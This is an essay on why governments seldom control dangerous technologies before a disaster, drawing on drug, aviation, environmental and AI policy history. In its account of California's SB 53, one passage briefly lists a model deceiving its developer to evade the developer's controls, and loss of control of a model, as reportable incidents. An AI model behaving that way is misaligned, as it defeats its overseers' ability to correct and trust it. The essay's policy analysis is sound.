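# Why states rarely take control of dangerous technologies before a crisis

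## What counts as state control, and what counts as a crisis

States have often imposed strong control on a dangerous technology only after it had done visible harm. People make this claim about medicines, aircraft, chemicals and nuclear power. In the past few years they have also made it about artificial intelligence, usually as a forecast that governments will leave the most capable AI systems in private hands until something goes badly wrong. Testing the claim against history requires precise definitions of "control" and "crisis". "Control" can mean anything from a reporting requirement to the seizure of a company, and people have used "crisis" to describe both a burst dam and a foreign satellite launch. With definitions this loose, the claim cannot be proved wrong, because some alarming event comes before nearly every law.

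State control is any binding government power over whether a technology is developed or used, how, and by whom. "State" means government at any level, so a Californian statute counts as well as a federal one. Promises that are not legally binding do not count, even if companies keep them. For example, on 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called morally binding. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the firms promised internal controls, outside audits and oversight by a board committee, but that the accord created no new regulatory requirements.

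De facto licensing, in which firms wait for government approval although no law requires it, is harder to classify. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* mentions reports that by mid-2026 AI executives had come to believe officials expected early access to their new models. A firm in that position may behave just like a licensed firm. But no court could enforce the practice, and a new administration could drop it quickly, so de facto licensing probably falls just outside the definition of state control.

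### The ladder of control

State control comes in levels, and each higher level moves more of the decision from the firm to the government.

The weakest form of state control is a disclosure duty, which lets a firm do much as it likes but makes it tell the government or the public about it. California's SB 53, a September 2025 statute on the largest AI developers, works mainly this way. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, and a transparency report with each new model. The developer must also report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law doesn't specify how safe a model has to be. The California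 Assembly's analysis of an earlier draft noted that the bill set no particular standards for developers' safety plans and required only an explanation. The final law goes a little further, because the state can penalize a developer that doesn't comply with its own published framework.

Under safety standards in the strict sense, the government decides what is safe enough. For example, American federal standards have required seat belts in new cars since 1968, but manufacturers certify their own vehicles and can sell them without anyone's permission.

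Licensing reverses that default by barring a firm from operating until the government approves it. No company may run a nuclear power reactor in the United States without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. If the regulator is slow, the firm has nothing to sell, whereas under a standards regime it could carry on.

The power to halt something already under way ranks above licensing because it reaches into a running business with customers who depend on it. The order is debatable, since a halting power that nobody ever uses weighs less on a company than a license it must win for every product. The US Federal Aviation Administration used such a power in March 2019, when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes, although it had certified the aircraft two years before. For AI, this power was still a proposal in September 2026, when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block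 unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would also put a duty of care on AI firms.

The strongest form of state control is a takeover, in which the government itself owns or operates what private actors previously ran. Hanna documents the American cases in *A History of Nationalization in the United States 1917–2009*. His summary on the history site Bunk includes passenger railroads in the 1970s, a large Chicago bank in the 1980s, and banks and carmakers in the 2000s.

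That list is longer than many Americans would expect, and it contains hundreds of companies from the Second World War and its aftermath alone. War is the best-known trigger for takeovers. But very few of the companies on the list were dangerous in the sense that matters here. The Independent Institute, an American think tank, traces many of the most drastic seizures to a threatened strike in an industry needed for war production. Officials wanted to secure goods such as steel or coal, not to protect anyone from them. The peacetime takeovers mostly rescued failing firms. Takeovers in response to a technology's dangers are much rarer, and most of the evidence on how states treat dangerous technologies concerns the middle of the ladder, which covers standards, licenses and powers to halt. There is therefore little evidence that states take control after a disaster if "control" means seizing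 companies.

Governments also use several rungs of the ladder at once. A reactor operator, for example, has to report incidents, meet standards, hold a license and shut down when told to. The Cairo Review's article describes formal seizure as the outer edge of a continuum and predicts that the United States will move toward it in stages. The first is visibility (reporting and model evaluations), the second is conditional permission, and the third is what the article calls operational integration, meaning classified development work and priority access to chips and power. In this forecast, outright nationalization becomes a serious option only if those stages disappoint the government or after a crisis. The first two stages fit the ladder reasonably well, but operational integration fits less well because the government is then largely a customer that wants more of the technology. Because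 the sequence is a forecast, it isn't evidence that states wait for a crisis before taking control.

### Three events that get called a crisis

A crisis is an event in which serious harm has occurred or is plainly under way, and which the public and officials believe demands a response. Daily traffic deaths seldom qualify, because people rarely see them as demanding one. A false rumor about the water supply does not qualify if nobody is ill, even though it can prompt a large official response.

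Harm that has happened is the plain case: the aircraft has crashed, the patients have fallen sick.

A declared emergency is a legal status that gives a government extra powers. A government can have one without a crisis, or go through a crisis without declaring one. Coates's *The Secret Life of Statutes* follows the Trading with the Enemy Act, which Congress passed in 1917 to prevent trade with Germany and its allies. Over the following century, the act became the basis for worldwide economic sanctions, which presidents applied in peace as well as war by declaring one emergency after another. Such declarations can remain in force long after the events that prompted them. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, after militants had taken American embassy staff hostage in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but later presidents kept renewing the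 emergency for decades.

Other events demonstrate power without harming anyone at home. The Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, injuring no one, and within a year the United States had a civilian space agency. The bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 killed tens of thousands of people in Japan but nobody in the United States, where Congress put atomic energy under a government commission the following summer. A capability jump in AI would be an event of this sort. The term here means a marked rise in what models can do that is visible to people outside the company that built them.

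American atomic law supports the claim that states rarely take control before a crisis if Hiroshima counts as a crisis, but is an exception if Hiroshima counts as a demonstration. A narrower definition of crisis, which excludes demonstrations, is better for testing the claim because it allows for evidence against it. Under that definition, a state that acts after a demonstration but before any harm at home has acted before a crisis.

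A warning shot is an incident that reveals a larger danger while doing limited harm itself. SB 53 calls both warning shots and disasters "critical safety incidents." Three of the four kinds require actual harm: a death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, a death or injury after a developer loses control of one, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. (The statute defines "catastrophic" as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident.) The fourth kind requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, but its totals will not be a count of crises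 because they can include incidents that harmed no one.

### Before which harm?

Even when "crisis" is clearly defined, it can be unclear whether a state acted before one. Suppose a company starts selling a wall-mounted home battery in 2001. In 2004 one catches fire and kills two people. Over the next six years similar fires kill a dozen more, one or two at a time. In 2010 the government requires a license for every new model. In 2013 old batteries, which the license does not cover, burn down an apartment block and kill 150 people.

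The government's license came six years after the first harm and three years before the worst. Two historians could therefore agree on every date but disagree about whether the government acted before the crisis, depending on which harm they count as the crisis.

Counting from the worst harm can also make an early control look late if the control works. Suppose the government had recalled the old batteries too, and the apartment block never burned. The worst harm on record would now be one of the small fires, and the license would look like a late reaction to it.

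State control is pre-crisis if a government imposes it before the technology has caused the kind of harm that officials want to prevent. If legislators in 2010 wanted to prevent house fires, they acted after that harm had occurred. If they were acting on engineers' warnings that a whole building could burn, they acted before the harm they feared, even though people had already died. Working out which harm legislators wanted to prevent requires reading the debates of the time, and they often have several in mind at once, so a few cases will stay arguable.

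### Frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. All five signed the September accord that Mascellino reported. The sixth signatory was the chipmaker Nvidia.

A statute needs a more exact test than "most capable", and SB 53 uses computing power. It defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A computing threshold lets a company work out before training whether the law will apply. The heavier duties fall on developers with revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

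The threshold of 10^26 operations already misses some advanced models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models his company had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he reasoned that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, so a threshold of 10^26 can let capable models through. Anthropic had been proposing a threshold of 10^25 since June. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, took the disclosure as bad news for any international agreement that relies on monitoring computing power. A reply pointed out that the largest Claude models may have used more than 10^26, since McCandlish said only "most".

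Other measures also have problems. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Pretraining loss tracks how well a model can compress text before the later training that teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. The looser definition by capability is enough for comparing AI with older technologies.

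### Five explanations for waiting

If states do tend to wait, one explanation is low salience. The public and officials give less attention to a danger that has hurt nobody yet than to other issues, so a politician gains little by preventing it. Another is uncertainty about harms, since before an accident nobody can say confidently how large the danger is or which rule would reduce it. Industry opposition also matters, because the firms that would pay for a control know who they are and have lobbyists, while most of the people it would benefit do not know that they need it. Officials may also lack legal authority. In 1952, for example, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that neither the Constitution nor any statute authorized a presidential order to seize the steel mills. Finally, taking control of private business without an evident emergency can damage a government's legitimacy, because it looks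 high-handed and may reduce trust and cooperation.

All five obstacles could be present together, and a large disaster tends to weaken all of them at once. It is therefore easier to tell which matters most from cases where no disaster has happened. If the main obstacle is low salience, a frightening but harmless event should lead a government to act nearly as readily as a deadly one. If it is uncertainty, convincing laboratory evidence should be enough to prompt action. If it is missing authority, governments that already have the necessary legal powers should act earlier than governments without them.

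Why states wait is a separate question from whether they should. A ministry might delay because a manufacturer lobbied it, and still turn out to be right because the suspected danger was never real. Another might delay after weighing the evidence honestly, and a thousand people might die. Judging either decision requires asking what officials could have known at the time and what harm acting early would have done, including depriving people of the technology's benefits. Uncertainty can be both the cause of a delay and a decent reason for one, while lobbying can cause a delay without giving any reason to think it was wise.

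## How well the record supports the pattern

Scholars of regulation have long assumed that new laws follow disasters. Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, call this a "commonplace assertion" and give examples ranging from a gas leak in India to Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, which eased the way for the first American food and drug law in 1906. In the usual account, a dramatic event shows the public what an unregulated market can do, people protest, and elected officials respond with a rule. Carpenter and Sin complained that almost nobody had examined this claim, and Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) quoted the complaint with approval in *Recalibrating risk*. Carpenter and Sin examined it using the American drug law of 1938, which looks about as favorable to the usual account as any case.

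### A poisoned medicine

In the early 1930s an American company could legally sell a drug that killed people, because the 1906 law banned false labels and drugs that fell short of their stated strength, but not harmful drugs. David Cavers, a law professor who helped draft the law's replacement, describes the campaign for it in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. Senator Royal Copeland introduced the first bill in June 1933. It would have let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) seize any drug that was dangerous when used as the label directed, but only once it was on sale. The drafters had instructions to leave the FDA as a policing body. Cavers thought licensing would have protected consumers much better, but that Congress would never have accepted it.

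The Senate passed a version in 1935 and the House passed another in 1936. They then failed to agree on which agency should police advertising. The Senate tried again in March 1937, but the House had still not acted by that autumn.

A salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an effective new drug against streptococcal infections. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts how the company's chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a deadly poison. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance, and Massengill sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide" from early September. It killed more than 100 people in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats. The FDA put nearly all of its 239 field inspectors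 and chemists on the search and, with the help of local officials and doctors, recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons. It had the power to seize the drug only because "elixir" implies alcohol and this product had none, so it could not have seized the same product if Massengill had called it a "solution".

Copeland soon introduced a separate bill to bar the sale of a new drug until its packer had an official finding that it was not unsafe. The version that President Franklin Roosevelt signed on 25 June 1938, as part of the main act, was milder. A manufacturer had to submit its safety tests and could start selling after 60 days unless the government refused or took more time. This was close to licensing, except that the regulator could not keep a drug off the market by doing nothing.

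A medical history, *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995), presents the whole act as Congress's reaction to the deaths. Cavers held the deaths directly responsible only for the section on new drugs, and wrote that there was "seldom reason to doubt" during those five years that some new law would pass. Ballentine, writing in the FDA's own magazine, thought that most of the arguments were over by 1937 and that the deaths hastened a stalled bill. These accounts are reasonably compatible. Without the deaths, Congress would probably have passed a food and drug law anyway, perhaps some years later, and manufacturers could have gone on selling untested drugs. Cavers even thought it quite possible that the poisoning would have happened under any of the earlier bills, though the FDA would have had firmer grounds for its seizures.

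The record gives less support to the part of the usual account about public outcry. According to Cavers, the *New York Times* seems to have put the bill on its front page only once in five years, and the general public knew little or nothing about it. Five months after the law passed, consumer organizations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had become of the bill. The deaths also did not end the opposition. In June 1938 the House approved a provision on court review so obstructive that the Secretary of Agriculture preferred keeping the old law, and negotiators had to soften it. The deaths seem to have influenced mainly the few legislators and officials already involved.

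### The takeover of airport screening

On 11 September 2001, nineteen hijackers seized four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. Since 1973 American airlines had been responsible for checking passengers and their hand luggage, and they mostly hired private security companies to do it. Ten weeks after the attacks, President George W. Bush signed the Aviation and Transportation Security Act. It gave the job to a new federal agency, the Transportation Security Administration, with a year to put government employees at the checkpoints. This was a true takeover, and it covered more than 400 airports. (Five airports kept contractors, under federal supervision, as a trial.)

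Officials had known for years that airport screening was poor. In government tests in 1987, screeners missed about a fifth of the dangerous objects. In the late 1990s, annual screener turnover at 19 large airports averaged more than 100 percent. Yet the proposed remedy was modest. In 1996 Congress had told the Federal Aviation Administration to start certifying screening companies, a form of licensing. The agency proposed a rule in January 2000 but had not finished it by the attacks of September 11, 2001.

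A smaller disaster had not led to a takeover. A bomb in the luggage of Pan Am Flight 103 killed 270 people in December 1988, but the aviation security law that Congress passed two years later left screening with the airlines. The 2001 attacks made some kind of stronger control almost inevitable, but Congress still disagreed about a takeover. The Senate voted 100 to 0 for a federal workforce, while the House rejected that plan by 218 to 214 and passed a bill that would have allowed contractors under federal supervision. The two chambers settled on a takeover in negotiations.

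This is also an odd example of a state taking control of a dangerous technology, because the government took over screening, which is a safeguard, and left the airlines and aircraft manufacturers in private hands. The screeners may not even have broken their rules, which did not expressly ban knives with blades shorter than four inches.

Proposals for control were already under discussion before the disasters that led to the laws of 1938 and 2001, and Congress then imposed stronger controls than those proposals contained. The pending drug bill relied on policing drugs after sale, and Congress added a review before sale. The pending rule on airport screening would have licensed the screening companies, but Congress had the federal government take over the work. The evidence doesn't suggest that the state would have done nothing in either case without the disaster.

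### Five environmental disasters

Two cases that fit the pattern cannot show how often disasters have such effects. Balleisen and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Kahn as evidence that crises do not always lead to regulation. Kahn examined whether five disasters that received heavy news coverage in the United States changed how members of the House of Representatives voted. The responses to the disasters varied widely.

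| Disaster | What happened | Main US response |
|---|---|---|
| Love Canal, 1978 | Toxic waste turned up beneath a neighborhood in New York State | Superfund, a federal program to clean up abandoned waste sites |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | A reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted down, with no immediate deaths | Better operator training and emergency plans, more resident inspectors |
| Bhopal, 1984 | A gas leak at a pesticide plant in India killed thousands | A duty on factories to report their chemical releases |
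| Chernobyl, 1986 | A Soviet reactor exploded, killing about 30 people within months | Little change in the rules for reactors |
| Exxon Valdez, 1989 | A tanker spilled over 10 million gallons of oil in Alaska | Liability for oil spills and a requirement for double hulls |

Kahn studied 380 House votes between 1973 and 2002 that the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, had selected as important. Fifteen were on bills tied to one of the five disasters. Kahn compared each representative's votes on those bills with the same person's votes on other environmental bills that year, so the result could not arise simply because some members were greener than others.

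Support for the fifteen bills was 5.4 percentage points lower, though it should have been higher if disasters make legislators more supportive of regulation. The absence rate also rose by 2.1 points, against an average of 9.8 percent. Kahn suspected that some opponents stayed away to avoid going on record against a popular cause.

Kahn's main explanation for the fall in support is that disasters change which bills reach a vote. The typical sponsor of an ordinary bill in the sample took the environmental side in 57 percent of votes, compared with 73 percent for the typical sponsor of a disaster bill. Strong environmentalists apparently used the opportunity to ask for more. Among votes where Kahn could identify the sponsor, support fell by 3.3 points. Once he accounted for the sponsor's record, the drop was less than one point and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This explains the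 negative result well, but it only brings the average effect up to about zero, and the usual account predicts a positive effect.

Support varied widely around the average. It was 15 points higher than usual on bills related to Love Canal and 27 points lower on bills related to Chernobyl. In 1975 and again in 1987, the House voted on whether to raise the limit on what the nuclear industry would have to pay after an accident. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both happened between the two votes, which allows an unusually direct before-and-after comparison. Of the members who voted both times, 25 switched from supporting a higher limit to opposing it, and only five switched the other way. Campaign money may explain some of the variation. Representatives who took no corporate donations were 5.7 points more likely than usual to support a disaster bill, and that support fell as the corporate share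 of donations rose.

Kahn's method has two relevant weaknesses. He compared votes within a single year, so he could not have detected a disaster's effect if it raised support for all environmental bills equally. The League also usually leaves uncontroversial votes out of its scorecard, so the data can miss votes on which a disaster had persuaded nearly everyone. After the Exxon Valdez spill, for example, the House passed an oil-spill liability bill by 375 to 5, although the two chambers had been deadlocked over such a law since 1975. Kahn's figures for that disaster are among the most negative of the five, yet the spill almost certainly helped to produce the law. His study is therefore better evidence about how legislators vote on contested bills than about whether disasters lead to state control.

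The table also shows that the number of deaths poorly predicts how much control follows. Bhopal was by far the deadliest of the five, but its first major effect on American law was a disclosure duty, the lowest rung of the ladder. In 2004 the office running that reporting program received $6.6 million of the Environmental Protection Agency's $8.37 billion budget, less than a tenth of one percent. Congress did add rules on preventing chemical accidents in 1990, after further accidents at American plants. Love Canal caused no immediate deaths, but it led to a program on which the agency had spent about $30 billion by 2000.

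Distance is one likely reason for the difference, since Bhopal was in India and Love Canal was a neighborhood in New York State. Kahn instead stresses the nature of the problem. Chemical companies were still in business, so the threat of fines or bad publicity could change their behavior. At an abandoned dump, nobody was left to threaten, so the government had to clean it up itself.

### One disaster, several responses

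The chapter by Balleisen and colleagues closes *Policy Shock* (2017), a volume of ten case studies of crises in offshore oil, nuclear power and finance, mostly from the United States, Europe and Japan. The volume's main finding is that governments respond to crises in very different ways. Some reorganize agencies or tighten standards, some require more transparency, and some make cosmetic changes that hide inaction.

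Governments responded differently to the reactor meltdowns at Fukushima in March 2011. Japan replaced its nuclear regulator. Germany, which had suffered no accident, decided within months to close all its reactors by 2022. The United States ordered safety upgrades and kept its reactors running. All three were reacting to the same event, so the differences must come largely from conditions that already existed in each country. Germany, for instance, had a strong anti-nuclear movement and had adopted an earlier plan to phase out nuclear power.

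The United States also responded differently to two oil spills. Congress passed a major law in the year after the Exxon Valdez ran aground. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig blew out in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers and spilling nearly five million barrels of oil, according to *Introduction* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017). That is roughly twenty times the Exxon Valdez spill. The government suspended deepwater drilling for some months, split up the agency responsible and tightened its rules, but Congress did not pass a comparable law on drilling safety.

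In other cases, very little follows a crisis. Balleisen and colleagues suggest mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as possible examples. Their caution was sensible, because whether a crisis counts as having brought no control can depend on how long afterward one looks. In June 2022, five years after their book appeared, Congress passed a modest gun law within weeks of the murder of 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas.

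Congress regulated without a crisis in 1990, when it created a program against acid rain to cut sulfur pollution from power plants. Acid rain had already been damaging lakes for years, so this was not pre-crisis control in the strict sense. But the harm had built up slowly, and no single catastrophe prompted legislators to act.

### The technologies nobody writes about

Balleisen and colleagues say they chose crises that were typically followed by some regulatory change, because they wanted to study how regulation changes rather than whether it does. That choice is reasonable for their purpose, but it means the book cannot be used to estimate how often a crisis leads to control, since it mostly leaves out crises that led to no change.

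The difficulty goes beyond one book. The claim that most controls followed crises is easily confused with the claim that crises usually bring control. A historian would check the first by collecting all the controls and counting how many came after a crisis, and the second by collecting all the crises and counting how many led to a control. The two proportions can be very different.

| | Controlled | Not controlled | Total |
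|---|---|---|---|
| Had a crisis | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Had no crisis | 10 | 70 | 80 |

In this example, the country controlled 50 percent of the technologies that had a crisis and 12.5 percent of those that did not, so a crisis made control four times as likely. Someone who studied only the 20 controlled technologies might conclude that crises hardly matter, because half of them were controlled without one.

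It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that crises lead to control when they have no effect. If 60 of the 100 technologies had a crisis, and the country controlled 12 of those afterward and 8 of the other 40, then 60 percent of all controls followed a crisis. But the chance of control was 20 percent in both groups, so the crises made no difference. Most controls followed a crisis only because most of the technologies had one.

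The claim that states *rarely* take control before a crisis is about the bottom row of the table, where the country in the example acted in 10 of 80 cases. Governments did act early to some extent on atomic energy, recombinant DNA and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Those cases show that early control is possible, but they do not refute the claim that it is rare. Testing that claim would also require counting the technologies that caused no crisis and that governments left alone, which make up the other 70 cases in the example. Hardly anyone writes the history of such cases, and many of those technologies may not have needed control.

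Even with all four numbers, the comparison would be hard to interpret. The two groups in the invented example can be alike in every other way, but real technologies that have crises are probably more dangerous to begin with. Governments might have controlled more of them anyway, as Cavers expected with drugs, and anyone who simply compared the groups would attribute the whole difference to the crises.

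Successful prevention also distorts the count. Suppose that five of the ten early controls in the example each stopped a crisis. Those five technologies still belong in the row without a crisis, where they look no more dangerous than the other 75, and a critic could fairly ask why the government controlled them. Usually nobody can answer, because the disaster that would have justified the control never happened. Occasionally another country provides a comparison. Ballentine, for example, credits the drug rules of 1938 with sparing the United States a thalidomide disaster like those in Germany and England.

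Neither Kahn's study nor *Policy Shock* supplies the missing numbers, so we cannot reliably estimate from the record how likely a crisis is to lead to control, or how likely a government is to act without one. The evidence about particular cases is much better, especially where we can compare a proposal made before the disaster with what the government did afterward. The drug and airport cases are strong evidence that a disaster can break a deadlock or move a government to a higher rung. Bhopal and Deepwater Horizon are reasons not to assume that it will.

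## Low salience and the weak political reward for prevention

When the poisoned elixir began killing people in 1937, a food and drug bill had been before Congress for four years and most of the public had never heard of it. Low salience is a common explanation for delays like this one. The argument rests on three premises:

1. Officials can deal with only a few issues at a time.
2. Voters reward help after a disaster, which they can see, more than prevention, which they usually can't.
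3. A technology that has not yet hurt anyone offers no victims to interview and no wreckage to film.

If these are all true, a politician who spends a year trying to prevent a hypothetical accident gives up a year of work that voters would have noticed. Politicians then put other business first, even when nobody opposes prevention.

### Crowded agendas

In recent two-year terms, members of Congress have introduced well over 10,000 bills and turned a few hundred into law. Most of the rest never get a vote, so a bill can fail because nobody powerful made time for it. Attention is less scarce across specialist agencies, since an aviation regulator and a drug regulator can write rules in the same week. Scarce attention therefore mainly delays controls that need a new law or a cabinet decision.

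A government can try to get around the problem by making officials list dangers in advance. Britain has published a National Risk Register since 2008. The 2017 edition estimated that an emerging infectious disease could cause symptoms in several thousand people and up to 100 deaths. Pandemic flu, listed separately, could cause 20,000 to 750,000 deaths. Covid-19 has since appeared on more than 200,000 British death certificates.

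The planners listed the danger but gave it far too little weight, partly because they underestimated the risk. They seem to have been thinking of outbreaks like SARS, which killed about 800 people worldwide in 2003 and nobody in Britain. More attention might have led someone to question the figure, but an official who trusted it had good reason to work on something else.

Britain's pandemic flu planning is better evidence of a crowded agenda, because officials knew that the threat was large. In 2016 an exercise called Cygnus showed that Britain was not ready for a severe flu pandemic. The official Covid-19 inquiry later found that the government had paused some of the follow-up work to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

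### What voters reward

The best-known evidence on voters comes from Healy and Malhotra (2009). *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* combined the results of five American presidential elections, from 1988 to 2004, with county records of disaster damage and federal disaster spending. Relief spending included payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness spending included flood defenses and earthquake plans. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of about 16 to 1.

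Healy and Malhotra estimated how the president's party's vote share in a county varied with each kind of spending over the previous three years. They controlled for disaster damage, the party's share at the last election, lasting differences between counties and anything that affected the whole country in a given year. They measured spending as ln(dollars per person + 1), so each extra dollar counts for less than the one before.

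The coefficient on relief was 0.454, so if a county's relief rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party could expect to gain 0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2), or about 0.77 percentage points. Each extra vote cost roughly $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. Relief helped only when the government paid it directly to individuals, and grants to local governments for jobs such as clearing debris won no votes. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to win votes with a safety rule, because a safety rule doesn't pay individuals.

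Voters apparently ignored a very good investment. Healy and Malhotra found that a 1 percent increase in preparedness spending over two four-year election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105 percent. One percent of the spending was $6.7 million, and 0.105 percent of the average damage was $49.4 million, so each dollar saved about $7.37 within one cycle. Flood defenses keep working after that, although they wear out. Assuming 4 percent interest and 6 percent depreciation a year, Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness was worth about $15 in total.

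The $15 figure is imprecise. Given the standard error on the underlying estimate, each dollar spent could plausibly save anywhere from $1.60 to $13 within one cycle. The figure is also an average over past projects, and the next project would probably save less if governments had already built the most urgent ones. But even the low end of the range is more than the dollar spent.

Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters "seem interested only in the cure." Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) disagreed in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, pointing out that election returns show what voters rewarded, which may differ from what they wanted. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69 percent would have put prevention ahead of relief and 20 percent the opposite. They also asked people how likely they were to re-elect an imaginary governor who had raised taxes and cut other programs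 to pay for disaster spending. The governor gained 3.3 times as much support from spending more on prevention as from spending more on relief.

Answers about hypothetical governors have no real consequences, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at actual votes. They found eleven referendums from 1990 to 2022 that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters, all put to voters by state legislatures in general elections. Voters approved 82 percent of them, compared with 75 percent of all legislative referendums in general elections over a similar period. With only eleven cases, one more defeat would have put prevention slightly below the average, and some of the votes came soon after a disaster. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the claim that the public doesn't care about prevention.

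Both studies can be right. The researchers told the people in the survey what the governor had done, but in a real election few voters know whether the president paid for a levee in their county. Politicians also seem to misjudge the public. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of research from 2022, reports that legislators typically believe the public cares more about relief. The premise about voters therefore holds in a weaker form: prevention wins few votes because few people notice it, and politicians expect it to win few.

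If prevention earns little political reward because voters don't notice it, publicity might help. In the late 1990s, the federal disaster agency FEMA ran Project Impact, which gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each and involved local businesses and leaders in preparing for disasters. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the change in the Democratic vote share was 1.9 points more favorable to the party in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra consider this only suggestive, since the counties may have differed in other ways. The Bush administration canceled the program in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. The program was later credited with limiting the damage.

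People who notice prevention are not always grateful for it. The US government spent more than $8 billion correcting its computers before 2000, when many programs would otherwise have misread the date. Very little went wrong on 1 January, and many people decided that the danger had been exaggerated.

Both studies are about public spending, so their findings may not fully apply to dangerous technologies. A levee has some natural supporters, including the contractors who will build it. The political reward for a license requirement could well be smaller, because the groups with a direct stake in it are mostly firms that would rather not apply for a license.

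### Victims and pictures

The political scientist Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) is the standard study of how disasters attract attention. It defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or suggests greater harm to come, and that affects a particular place or group of people. The public and policymakers must also learn of it at about the same time. If officials learn first, they can prepare an explanation or keep the matter quiet. By this definition, a dangerous failure that an AI company discovers in its own laboratory and reports privately is not a focusing event. A warning shot could be one, because it suggests greater harm to come.

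Birkland examined hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, largely through testimony at congressional hearings. He found that such events can change which issues dominate the agenda and can mobilize both groups that want change and groups that want to limit the damage to their own position. A disaster alone was not enough to make Congress consider prevention, because the effect depended on who was already organized. Seismologists and engineers had ideas about reducing earthquake damage and used earthquakes to promote them. No comparable group did this for hurricanes, and the hearings that followed them were mostly about relief.

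Pictures of a disaster elsewhere can also build support for prevention. In January 2005, experts described the flood danger in California's Central Valley as a "ticking time bomb," but little happened. Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In November 2006, 64 percent of California's voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control. Supporters had cited Katrina in their ballot argument. The measure won 67 percent in Los Angeles County, even though most of the money would not directly benefit the county.

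Californians could learn from Louisiana because levees are much the same in both places. The premise about victims is therefore weak for familiar hazards and much stronger for a new technology, which may not yet have caused a disaster anywhere.

### How windows open and close

Attention alone does not produce a law. The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists in the late 1970s about health and transportation policy. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three largely independent streams in policymaking. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as a problem government should deal with, often because of a disaster or a worrying statistic. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals, sometimes for years before anybody asks for them. The political stream consists of elections, changes of administration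 and shifts in the national mood.

A policy window opens when a change in the problem or political stream gives people a chance to connect the problem, policy and political streams. Someone usually has to connect them, and Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs. The 1938 drug law fits this description quite well. The deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide were the problem, the stalled bill was the proposal, and Senator Copeland was a willing sponsor. If the elixir had gone on sale in 1932, before there was a bill, the same deaths might have led to little more than an investigation.

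Kingdon's account fits past laws too easily, because a historian can always find a problem, a proposal and a favorable political moment once a law has passed. It is more useful beforehand, for checking which of the three is missing.

Opportunities for political action end because public attention moves on. In his 1972 essay *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. In the first, only experts and a few interest groups care about a problem, though it may already be quite bad. In the second, a dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel confident that society can fix the problem. In the third, they discover that fixing it would be expensive and that many people, perhaps including themselves, benefit from the arrangements that cause it. In the fourth, they grow discouraged or bored, and interest declines. In the fifth,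 the issue gets only occasional attention.

Public concern about an issue can fall within months of a crisis. According to Gallup (2022), 55 percent of American voters rated gun policy as extremely important to their vote in June 2022, shortly after the Uvalde school shooting. Four months later the figure was 17 points lower. Congress had passed a gun law in between, so some voters may have stopped worrying because the government had acted.

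Concern about flooding seems to have faded in New Orleans too. In late 2006, 30 percent of residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The two surveys asked different questions, and engineers had repaired many of the levees by the second one, so the real decline was probably smaller than the gap between those numbers.

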